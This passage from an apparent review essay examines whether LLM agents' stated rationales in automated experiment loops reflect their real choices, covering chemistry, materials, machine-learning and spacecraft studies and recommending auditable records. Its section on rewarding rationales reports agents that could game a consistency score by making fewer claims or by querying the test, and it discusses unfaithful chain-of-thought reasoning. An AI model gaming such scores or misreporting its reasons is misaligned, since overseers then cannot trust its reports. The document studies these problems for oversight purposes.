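A reader of one of these traces could easily approve a plan to explore and miss that the batch barely explores. Anyone with the table of past experiments can check this by calculating how far each proposal is from the nearest past experiment.

### Why these studies disagree

The difference in models explains much of the conflict between the two gene studies. Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 had the same data and prompts, but only 4.6 did significantly better with true results, finding 59% more hits than with shuffled ones. Gupta and colleagues tested an older Claude model and two small open ones. Wainrib and colleagues also point to their larger number of runs, but that can't be the main reason. All three models Gupta and colleagues tested did slightly worse with true results, and more runs would have been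 very unlikely to reveal a gain as large as Sonnet 4.6's.

The task and prompt may explain some of the rest. The image data contain families of genes with similar effects, which an agent can exploit once it finds one member. The prompt pointed these families out. Nobody has yet run Sonnet 4.6 on the five earlier datasets with the earlier prompt, which would separate the model's effect from those of the task and prompt.

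The apparent conflict with the biochemical study comes mostly from what the researchers measured. Akke and colleagues suggest that the models in the shuffled test may have been searching near the listed genes regardless of their results. Shuffling leaves the list of genes unchanged, so it would hardly affect such a search. This could explain the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it can't fully explain the result for Sonnet 4.6, which did much worse when the same list carried false results.

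### Giving the agent false beliefs

Cissé and colleagues in the Liverpool group changed the beliefs instead of the data. Before the first experiment, they added a list of hypotheses to the hydrogen simulation, presented as suggestions from the research team. Five of the six "bad" hypotheses reversed what the group knew to be true, including one that favoured adding dyes, and the sixth was neutral. The "good" list was essentially the opposite, and a third list mixed the two. Each row of the table covers 20 runs of o3 with BO and gives hydrogen rates in µmol/h.

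| Attached hypotheses | Mean after 25 experiments (SD) | Mean after 150 experiments (SD) | Reached the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 (3.6) | 25.3 (2.9) | 4 |
| Good | 18.0 (1.2) | 25.8 (4.4) | 2 |
| Mixed | 5.0 (3.2) | 21.6 (3.6) | 0 |
| Bad | 2.0 (2.3) | 20.8 (7.0) | 4 |

The hypotheses affected the early choices. After 25 experiments, the runs with good hypotheses averaged nine times the rate of those with bad ones. By the end, the good list made no detectable difference compared with no list (p ≈ 0.7), while the bad list still lowered the rate by 4.5 µmol/h on average (p ≈ 0.01).

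The runs with the bad list ended at very different rates because the model stopped acting on the false beliefs at different times. In run (vi), the model tried dyes in the first five batches. After batch 6, it wrote that dyes and large volumes of additives suppressed the rate, and cited a mixture with both bases and a little salt that had given 6.47 µmol/h. It largely stopped using dyes, and the run ended at 27.94 µmol/h, just short of the maximum.

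Run (vii) received the same list but never dropped the dyes, and BO's proposals didn't lead it away from them either. The model's closing recommendations included a suggestion to check whether one of the dyes was breaking down during the reaction and, if so, to "test more robust organic dyes". A chemist who read only that recommendation might find it sensible, because dyes do break down under light, but the results table would show that the dyes had been the problem all along.

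Cissé and colleagues judge that the other 19 runs recovered at least partly, and credit the model's reasoning about the data. Bayesian optimization (BO) probably helped too. The list wasn't an input to BO, so BO tried mixtures that the bad hypotheses would have ruled out, and the model could learn from the results. Repeating the test with o3 alone would show how much of the recovery depended on BO.

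This experiment shows that beliefs supplied by people can change the model's choices, but not whether a reason the model writes itself can do the same. In run (vi), the comment about dyes and the move away from dyes could both have come from hidden reasoning about the data, in which case deleting the comment would not have changed the choice.

### Editing a reason that the model wrote

A researcher could test a stated reason directly by using Yeow and colleagues' method of restarting a laboratory campaign from a saved copy. In a run like the o3 one that proposed testing the two bases together, the researcher could delete or reverse the earlier comment that disilicate might help. Twenty restarts with the original comment and twenty with the edit would show whether the comment affected how often the model proposed disilicate.

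A clear difference in the choices would be good evidence that the written reason mattered. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the table of results would still be in the prompt and the model might work out the same idea again from the correlations. The model might also have had two reasons, each enough on its own. For example, bases raise the pH and also make cysteine a better electron donor, so a model could still choose the same mixture after one of these reasons was removed.

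Hidden reasoning also limits the test, because with a closed model the researcher can edit only the visible commentary, and the model will write new hidden reasoning in every restart. The test would therefore show how much earlier commentary influences later batches, but not whether the rationale printed above four proposed mixtures produced them.

### Testing a claim by removing what it names

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, use the fourth kind of test. They leave the agent's reasoning alone and change the thing it designed. Their agent designs machine-learning pipelines, each of which consists of a set of input features, a type of model and the model's settings. It also writes a rationale for each design. A parser with fixed rules splits the rationale into claims of three kinds, and software builds a counterfactual for each claim, which is a version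 of the pipeline that contradicts the claim and keeps everything else the same:

| Claim | Counterfactual |
|---|---|
| A feature is important | Remove the feature and retrain |
| This type of model suits the data | Use another type |
| This setting is a good one | Change the setting |

The Rationale Consistency Score is the average loss of performance over all *n* claims:

RCS = (1/n) · Σ max(0, Q(P) − Q(P without C))

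Here Q(P) is the accuracy of the original pipeline, and Q(P without C) is the accuracy of a version altered to contradict claim C. The claim scores zero if the altered pipeline is at least as accurate as the original.

Suppose an agent designs a pipeline to predict which bank customers will repay a loan, and the pipeline is right 75.0% of the time. The agent makes three claims in its rationale: the state of the customer's current account is an important feature, boosted decision trees suit the data, and a tree depth of 4 is best. These figures are invented.

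| Claim | Change | New accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account status is important | Remove it and retrain | 0.726 | 0.024 |
| Boosted trees suit the data | Use logistic regression | 0.744 | 0.006 |
| A depth of 4 is best | Use a depth of 8 | 0.752 | 0 |

The first claim passes easily, the second passes narrowly, and the third fails because the deeper trees did slightly better. The score is (0.024 + 0.006 + 0)/3 = 0.010.

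The version that Lee and colleagues ran adds several adjustments. It ignores very small losses as noise and enlarges big ones. The 0.024 loss would count as about 0.026, which raises the score to 0.0106. If a rationale names three or more important features, the software removes them all together in one test. It does this because features that carry the same information can substitute for one another, so removing either alone might do no harm even if the pipeline needs one of the two. However, a joint test can't show which of the claims was right.

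A high score means that the stated reasons are true of the pipeline, but the agent may have chosen the pipeline for other reasons. If it copied the account feature from a tutorial and added the explanation afterwards, removing the feature would still lower the accuracy, and the claim would pass. This test is a strong form of the second of the four checks, whether the reason matches the data, but it does not address the fourth.

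That still makes it useful to a chemist. For the entry on the two bases, the counterfactual is the same mixture without disilicate, which is close to the comparison missing from the model's own four proposals. The simulation could give the result immediately.

In a real laboratory, the test would need many more measurements because of noise. If single measurements have a standard deviation of 10%, detecting a 10% fall in the rate with 80% power takes about 17 measurements of each mixture, or 34 vials for one claim. Testing each mixture only once would also inflate the score, because the formula counts losses and ignores gains. A claim about an ingredient that does nothing would score 0.56 standard deviations on average, which is a spurious loss of about 1.1 µmol/h at a rate of 20 µmol/h and the same 10% standard deviation.

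### Rewarding the agent for reasons that pass

An operator might want to reward an agent for claims that survive such tests. Lee and colleagues examined whether the score would stay meaningful if an agent searched for designs that raise it. The obvious way to cheat is to make fewer claims. In the loan example, dropping the failed claim about tree depth raises the score from 0.010 to 0.015 without changing the pipeline.

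They used one language model, Solar Pro 3, on six datasets with three seeds each. The search tried to maximise accuracy plus the score times a weight λ. To measure how much the score could influence the search, they divided its average contribution by the standard deviation of the accuracy:

ρ = average(λ · RCS) / SD(Q)

With a weight of 0.1, an average score of 0.010 and accuracies that vary by 0.02, ρ is 0.05, so the score can hardly affect which design wins. In the group's original set-up, ρ was only 0.007 to 0.089. Finding no cheating there would have meant nothing, because the agent had almost no incentive to cheat.

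Raising the weight increased ρ to as much as 63.7. At the highest weight, the score changed which pipeline the search reported in 13 of 18 runs, lowering accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The agent still didn't make significantly fewer claims, and its claims didn't do consistently better on unseen data.

When the researchers explained the scoring rule and told the agent to make fewer claims, it made 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six datasets, so it was capable of shortening its lists. Lee and colleagues think it didn't discover this strategy on its own mainly because its feedback never included the number of claims and the searches were short (at most 38 proposals). An agent that searched for longer or could see the count might well discover it.

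Giving the agent access to the test had more worrying effects. In another experiment, before committing to a design and a rationale, one version of the agent could ask up to four times per round how much accuracy would fall without a given feature. The table shows the three datasets where the score on unseen data fell most.

| Dataset | Claims per round, without → with access | Claims that passed | Score on unseen data |
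|---|---|---|---|
| Loan risk | 12.4 → 11.7 | 40% → 50% | 0.034 → 0.016 |
| Madelon (artificial data) | 25.6 → 14.8 | 50% → 51% | 0.188 → 0.095 |
| Product descriptions | 17.6 → 12.6 | 54% → 49% | 0.069 → 0.024 |

On the loan data, the agent's claims passed more often while the score on unseen data halved. Someone who saw only the pass rate would have thought the rationales were improving. Part of the fall may come from the scoring. The software caps the losses for pipelines with ten features or fewer, and all three winning loan pipelines with access were that small. On the other three datasets, the score on unseen data barely changed.

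Lee and colleagues also happened to run one configuration twice with the same seeds, which shows how much of this could be chance. The number of claims differed by up to 11.4% between the two sets of runs, and the score on unseen data changed by a factor of 0.61 to 2.71. All the falls in the table are outside that range, but one repeat gives only a rough idea of the noise. A laboratory that scored the rationales from a single run could easily mistake ordinary variability for a change in their quality.

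### Research on reasoning in general

Researchers doubted stated reasoning well before these agents existed. Lee and colleagues cite two 2023 papers, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, as evidence that a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, can systematically misrepresent how the model reached that answer. Researchers can test this by cutting a chain short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the final answer changes.

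*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) reviews the later evidence. When researchers alter a model's written reasoning, the answer sometimes changes and sometimes doesn't. More recent work indicates that reasoning models often leave out factors that influenced their answers, and may settle on an answer before writing much of the reasoning. People have similar limitations. In one experiment Wang cites, researchers secretly switched the outcome of people's choices, and the people gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made.

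Wang writes about language models that explain human decisions, but one of the arguments applies equally to design logs. Before treating a rationale as an explanation, a researcher should ask whether a weaker system could have produced it. One such system is a predictor followed by a narrator, in which one part makes the choice and another writes a persuasive story about it. If the narrator's stories are just as persuasive, a rationale's persuasiveness is no evidence that it tracks the real cause of the choice.

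In a design loop, a researcher could easily take batches that Bayesian optimization (BO) chose by formula and ask a language model for a rationale for each. The formula is known and uses no chemistry. If chemists rated these rationales as highly as those from an agent that chose its own batches, the ratings would show only that the model writes good rationales.

The design-loop studies suggest that a trace may be more reliable on some points than on others. In the biochemical study, the models' proposals matched what they wrote about the best options fairly well, but not what they wrote about exploring. A single faithfulness score for a whole trace would hide that difference.

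### Whether a sound argument is enough

A chemist who only has to approve the next batch may not care whether the model's stated reason caused its choice, because a sound argument justifies the experiment either way. When a colleague thinks of an experiment on a hunch and justifies it later, scientists likewise judge the justification on its merits. Wang also accepts that rationales are useful for communicating possible reasons and suggesting hypotheses, even without evidence that they reveal the cause of a decision.

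The reply is right about sound arguments, but a reader often knows only that an argument is convincing, not whether it is sound. A fluent model may be able to defend a poor batch almost as well as a good one. Suppose half of all batches are good, and a chemist finds the argument convincing for 80% of good batches and 75% of poor ones. A convincing argument then raises the chance that the batch is good from 50% to only about 52%. To do better, the chemist has to check the premises against the results, using the rationale as a guide.

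A sound argument for one batch also doesn't show that the batch was the best use of the experiments. A different batch may have an equally sound argument, but the log usually contains only the argument for the one the model proposed. If a bias drove the choices, such as always staying close to earlier mixtures, each batch could have a good argument even though the campaign explored only one small part of the design space.

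An unfaithful rationale is also a poor guide to correcting the agent. For example, an agent might keep using too little platinum and give reasoning that misreads a formula. Correcting the misreading will fix the next batch if it caused the low dose. If the agent was instead copying published doses, it will revise its rationale but propose the same dose.

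## System designs that make choices easier to check

An operator can design the loop to make some parts of a choice easier to check, even though a log can't show whether the stated reason produced the choice. The software can make the agent commit to a prediction before each experiment, keep different kinds of reasoning apart, or test every proposal against a statistical model.

### Predictions fixed before the result

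*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes an agent that develops software for steering one spacecraft towards another. On each turn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposes training settings for a small neural network, such as its width or learning rate. A program trains the network, measures how far from the target the network leaves the spacecraft, and returns the score. The experiments run on a computer but follow the same loop as laboratory experiments.

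The agent can't answer in free text. To propose an experiment, it has to fill in a form with these fields:

- a hypothesis
- the settings to change, and which part of the search space they belong to
- the mechanism by which the change should help
- a comparison with the best result so far
- a numerical failure prediction, meaning a result that would count against the hypothesis

The last field is the most useful to a reader. Suppose the best network so far misses by 4.0 m on average, and the agent proposes a wider one, reasoning that the current network is too small to learn the manoeuvre. The agent can defend this free-text rationale whether the new network misses by 3.7 m, by saying that extra width helps, or by 4.2 m, by saying that a wider network needs longer training. But if the agent wrote beforehand that the hypothesis fails unless the average miss drops below 3.5 m, the hypothesis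 fails in both cases, and a short program can record this without interpreting any text.

The threshold has to allow for noise. On this task, training the baseline network ten times with different seeds gave an average miss of 4.04 m, with a standard deviation of 0.26 m. If the wider network had the same spread and a true average of 3.4 m, the miss from a single training run would still exceed 3.5 m about 35% of the time.

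If an agent also states a probability, readers can score its confidence. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − outcome)², where *p* is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose an agent gives each of 20 proposals a 70% chance of beating the current best, and 8 of them do. Its score is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.7² = 0.33. Saying 40% every time would have scored 0.24, so the agent was overconfident. Readers can't score the "medium" confidence in the Liverpool entry on the two bases this way because it has no number.

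Jain and Linares don't report how often the agent's predictions were correct. After each run, their software compares the result with the previous best, not with the agent's failure prediction.

They did test the final results by retraining the leading networks with ten new seeds, and the order sometimes changed. On a harder task, docking without entering a forbidden zone, the network with the best single score (0.33, where lower is better) averaged 0.61 over the new seeds. A wider network averaged 0.38 with much less spread, so they chose it. They also undid the agent's changes one at a time, a counterfactual test like those in the previous section, and found that only more demonstrations and longer training mattered much for docking. These checks show that the improvement is real and where it came from, without relying on what the agent wrote about it.

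### Predictions with their outcomes

*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) prints some advance predictions next to the results. The agents looked for solid battery materials that conduct lithium ions, and a robot in a sealed glovebox mixed and heated metal chloride powders to make the samples. The goal was a highly conductive material with a crystal structure called spinel, but many samples also contained other crystals, some of which conduct lithium well.

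One of the agents often wrote a "decision rule" stating which results would support its hypothesis. The table gives shortened versions of three of these rules. Conductivity is in millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm).

| Sample | Hypothesis | Rule written beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | Higher heat destroys a useful disorder in the crystal | Supported if conductivity at least halves and impurities appear or the X-ray fit worsens | Fell from 0.119 to 0.040, with 30% impurity: supported |
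| 309 | An yttrium-rich impurity causes that loss | Supported if the impurity is absent and conductivity is at least 0.10; rejected if it is below about 0.06 without the impurity | Impurity absent, conductivity 0.009: rejected |
| 350 | An indium-rich impurity boosts conductivity | Supported if the impurity goes and conductivity is at most 0.08; rejected if the sample is pure spinel and at least 0.11 | Indium impurity gone, but 33% yttrium impurity, conductivity 0.111: neither |

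Sample 262 passed its test, but the rule couldn't separate two possible causes of the lower conductivity, the loss of disorder and the impurity. The agent later proposed sample 309 to test the impurity explanation. That sample failed clearly, although it contained 16% of an indium-rich impurity that the rule didn't cover.

A chemist can find a weak rule before the experiment runs. For sample 345, the agent suspected that the yttrium-rich impurity explained a high conductivity, and planned to remove the impurity with more heat. Under the agent's rule, the hypothesis would gain support if the impurity and the conductivity both fell, would still stand if neither fell, and would lose support only if the impurity fell but the conductivity didn't. The impurity fell by about a third, from 18.3% to 12.0%, while the conductivity fell by only 2%. This result is closest to the outcome that counts against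 the hypothesis, but the rule set no threshold for what counted as a fall.

Fei and colleagues printed these entries because they belong to a promising family of materials, so readers can't use them to estimate the predictions' overall success rate. The laboratory's software prompts a language model after every experiment to compare the outcome with the original justification, so publishing a tally of those comparisons would take little extra work.

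### Keeping two kinds of reasoning apart

Fei and colleagues argue that most agents mix two kinds of reasoning. Abductive reasoning looks for an explanation of a surprising result, and inductive reasoning looks for a general pattern in many results. When one prompt covers both, a reader can't tell which of them led to a proposal, or whether the model was repeating an association from its training data. They therefore gave the two jobs to separate workflows, all based on GPT-5:

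| Workflow | Task | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormality detection | Find a sample that behaves unlike similar ones, suggest a cause and design a test | Composition and temperature |
| Pattern finding | Find trends in many samples and apply them to new compositions | Composition |
| Pattern finding with BO | Choose from 40 compositions suggested by BO, with small changes if needed | Composition |

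The third workflow replaced the second after sample 289, when the researchers judged that they had enough data for BO. The researchers designed the first 77 of the campaign's 352 samples and 12 later ones, and the agents designed the other 263.

Fei and colleagues count a sample as successful if it is mostly spinel and its conductivity is above 0.05 mS/cm. They report a fourfold improvement in the success rate, from 1.33% in the agents' first 75 samples to 5.33% in their last 75. That is a rise from one successful sample to four, which chance could easily produce (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37).

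The abnormality workflow mostly kept the same elements and changed their proportions or the temperature, while the pattern workflows more often introduced new elements. Part of this difference came from the design, because only the abnormality workflow could change the temperature.

Knowing which workflow made a proposal helps a reader decide what to check. The reader can check whether a follow-up to a surprising result isolates the suspected cause, or whether a proposed pattern holds in the data. But the workflow label only identifies the prompt, and a model can depart from its prompt. For example, the justification for sample 168, from the abnormality workflow, opens with the aim of pushing the conductivity above 0.1 mS/cm. This is ordinary optimisation, and the agent bases the aim on a trend across earlier samples.

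The split also introduced a new kind of mismatch. In the justification for sample 200, the pattern workflow aimed for a pure spinel at 450–500 °C, but the software controlled the temperature and set it to 400 °C. The sample came out with about 14% impurities. A reader can catch this mismatch by comparing the justification with the settings.

Fei and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini break the justifications into single factual claims and sort them by source, which could help readers more directly. About 80% of the claims referred to the laboratory's own results, which a reader can look up, and 20% relied on outside knowledge. The researchers used these counts to study how the agents' sources changed over time, but they don't report how many claims were true.

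They claim only that the split gives "some traceability" and report no test of whether it helped anyone judge a proposal. A trial like the one outlined earlier could compare proposals from one combined prompt with proposals from the split.

### Screening proposals with a statistical model

LLINBO, Chang and colleagues' hybrid of BO and a language model, doesn't use the language model's rationale. The three rules described earlier for combining the two are Transient, Justify and Constrained. They differ in how closely they check the model's proposal.

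Transient doesn't examine the language model's candidate. On turn *t* of *T*, the software runs BO's candidate with probability p_t and the language model's otherwise. In their simulations, Chang and colleagues set p_t = *t*²/*T*, up to a maximum of 1. In a run of 150 experiments, BO would choose every experiment from the 13th onward, and the language model would choose only about eight on average.

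Justify rejects the model's candidate *x* if its upper confidence bound is too far below the best available:

score(*x*) ≤ highest score − ψ_t

In the earlier example with β = 2, mixture B had the highest score, 17, and mixture A scored 14. If the model proposes A, the proposal passes only if the tolerance ψ_t is above 3. Chang and colleagues divide the starting tolerance by the turn number, *t*. If the scores stayed the same and the starting tolerance were 5, A would pass on the first turn but fail on the second, when the tolerance is 2.5.

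Constrained uses the candidate only if at least one of S_t draws from the Gaussian process exceeds κ, the highest current prediction. The chance of that is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^S_t, where *q* = Φ((μ(*x*) − κ)/σ(*x*))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose κ is 12 and the model proposes a mixture with a predicted rate of 9 and a standard deviation of 1. Each draw has a 0.13% chance of exceeding 12. Chang and colleagues use 10,000/*t*² draws on turn *t*. The proposal is therefore almost certain to pass on turn 1, but has a 13% chance on turn 10 and a 0.1% chance on turn 100. The screen passes nearly every proposal early, when the Gaussian process has little data, and becomes strict later.

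All three rules come with a mathematical guarantee about cumulative regret, which is the total shortfall from the best possible result:

R_T = Σ [f(x*) − f(x_t)]

Here x* is the best possible experiment and x_t is the one the loop ran on turn *t*. With high probability, R_T grows no faster than γ_T√T, apart from logarithmic factors, where γ_T measures how much *T* experiments can reveal about the function. For common types of Gaussian process, this bound grows more slowly than *T*, so the average shortfall per experiment tends to zero. For Transient and Justify, the proof limits the language model's total leeway by requiring that the sums of (1 − p_t) and of ψ_t grow no faster than √T.

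The guarantee holds even if the language model's advice is deliberately bad. It assumes that the true function roughly matches the smoothness built into the Gaussian process, and that β follows a particular formula, but Chang and colleagues used a different formula in their experiments. They call the result "no-harm", but it concerns how fast the shortfall grows over a long run, so a laboratory with 150 experiments could still do worse with the hybrid than with BO alone.

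To test the rules, Chang and colleagues replaced the language model's suggestions with random points on three mathematical test functions. Transient and Constrained kept improving and generally beat random search, while Justify was more cautious. The team also used Transient to tune a 3D printer that was leaving unwanted strings of plastic between parts. It reached almost no stringing in ten prints and did better than BO or a language model alone. Each method was run only once, so ordinary run-to-run variability could explain the difference. Transient chooses by a weighted coin toss, so it didn't screen any proposals in the physical test.

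An expert can recompute Justify's decisions like any other BO score, and errors in the rationale don't affect them. For example, the platinum error in the Liverpool campaign wouldn't have affected such a screen, which uses solution volumes and measured rates, not the salt's formula. But the screen relies on the fitted model, so it can reject a good idea from chemistry because nearby mixtures performed badly for another reason. An expert could then find the argument for overruling it only in the rationale.

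### An auditable log that nobody audited

In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Qwen3.6 27B, tune a simulation of anal cancer that health economists use to compare screening programmes. The language model adjusted ten probabilities until the simulated cancer rates matched published ones. Each was the yearly probability that a precancerous lesion heals in one age group. A run consisted of a starting guess and 15 proposals, each with a rationale of one to four sentences.

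The paper calls the resulting record "fully auditable a posteriori" and recommends it for regulated settings, where modellers have to justify their decisions. The evidence for its claims varies:

| Claim | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|
| The log records every proposal, its rationale, the simulated rates and the errors by age group | Excerpts from two runs |
| The method finds good fits with few simulations | Ten runs per setting, with 16 simulations each against 110 for a BO method. The median error was about 27 times lower without a constraint, and similar with one |
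| Accepted proposals obey the rule that healing becomes no more likely with age | Software checks nine inequalities before each simulation |
| A reader can identify rationales that conflict with the errors or with clinical knowledge | None: the paper reports no reader trying |

One of the published excerpts shows what such a reader might have found. Before the run, the model had summarised the simulation's code and written that healing rates would generally need to fall with age. In its second proposal, it made them rise with age, from 0.28 to 0.33, because the absolute errors were larger in the older groups. The overall error fell by 94%, but the simulation now underestimated cancer in the oldest group by 7.5%. By the end, the fit was excellent, but the healing rates went up and down between neighbouring age groups, which makes little clinical sense.

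This run had no age rule, so the model didn't break any instructions. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues present the excerpt as an example of the agent using the errors well and don't mention the conflict with the agent's own summary. In the runs with the age rule, the software would have rejected the second proposal without anyone reading the rationale.

### What a record needs

A record that lets others repeat or check a run has to include more than the rationales and the results:

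| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, or the weights | A provider can change the model behind a name |
| Temperature, reasoning effort, seed, token limits and software version | Any of these can change the proposals |
| Every prompt and attached file | One attached paper changed how much salt the Liverpool agent used |
| Search queries and copies of the documents found | The same search may return something else later |
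| Raw outputs, including rejected or badly formatted ones | The software may have run something the model didn't propose |
| The results as the agent saw them at the time, with later corrections marked | The agent chose on the basis of the uncorrected values |
| Abandoned runs, and why they stopped | Readers need to know how many attempts a result took |

Readers can easily overlook corrections to the data. Fei and colleagues corrected the conductivity values of 13 samples during the lithium campaign, so a reader who compares an early justification with the final dataset could wrongly conclude that the agent misquoted a value.

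A laboratory that makes several runs and publishes only the successful one would make the agent look far more reliable than it is. Jain and Linares's software keeps one log of successful experiments and another of every proposal, including invalid ones, but a laboratory would also have to keep the logs of whole runs it abandoned.

A detailed record also lets readers check the researchers' own account. Fei and colleagues write that an early scandium sample performed poorly because the initial temperature of 450 °C was too low for a complete reaction. But their supplement lists that sample at 400 °C and the agent's 450 °C version as a later follow-up.

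### Replaying a run and reproducing it

With such a record, other researchers can replay a run or reproduce it. To replay it, they follow the same path again, either from the saved outputs or by having the same model regenerate them from the same seed. This confirms that the log is complete and that the stated inputs led to the stated proposals, but it doesn't show whether the run was lucky. To check that, they reproduce it by starting new runs with the same set-up and fresh random draws, and see whether these end with a similar result.

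Gómez-Guillén and colleagues say that their results "reproduce across runs under the same configuration" on their own computer, which is a replay in the terms used here. They note that users of a hosted model would also need the provider to pin its version. Their ten runs with different seeds are a better guide to reproducibility. With the age rule, all ten ended with an error within a factor of two of the BO method's median.

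If a provider withdraws a model, researchers can still replay the run from saved outputs, but they can't reproduce it by generating those outputs again. They can only test whether a different model gets a similar result.

Repeating the winning experiment is a separate check from rerunning the agent. Jain and Linares retrained their best networks ten times, which shows that the networks are good. But they ran the agent only once on each task, and they acknowledge that they haven't measured how much its search varies from run to run.

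Restarting an agent from a saved point costs very little compared with laboratory work. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues estimate that their method would cost about €0.10 per proposal with Claude Opus 4.7, or €1.60 per run. At that price, 20 restarts of one decision would cost €2, and 20 complete simulated runs would cost €32. Longer histories cost more, and the lithium agents read up to about 80 samples, or roughly 30,000 tokens. Even at ten times the price, 20 restarts would cost €20.

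Making the samples takes far longer than restarting the agent. The lithium campaign lasted 53 days, so 20 repeats in the same laboratory would take almost three years. Each heating cycle takes about 21 hours, and the two furnaces hold six samples each. Testing one proposal from each of 20 restarts would take at least two cycles, or about 42 hours, and more if the samples needed different temperatures. A laboratory could restart the agent at every important decision and make only the samples on which the restarts disagree, plus a few on which they agree, in case the restarts share an error.
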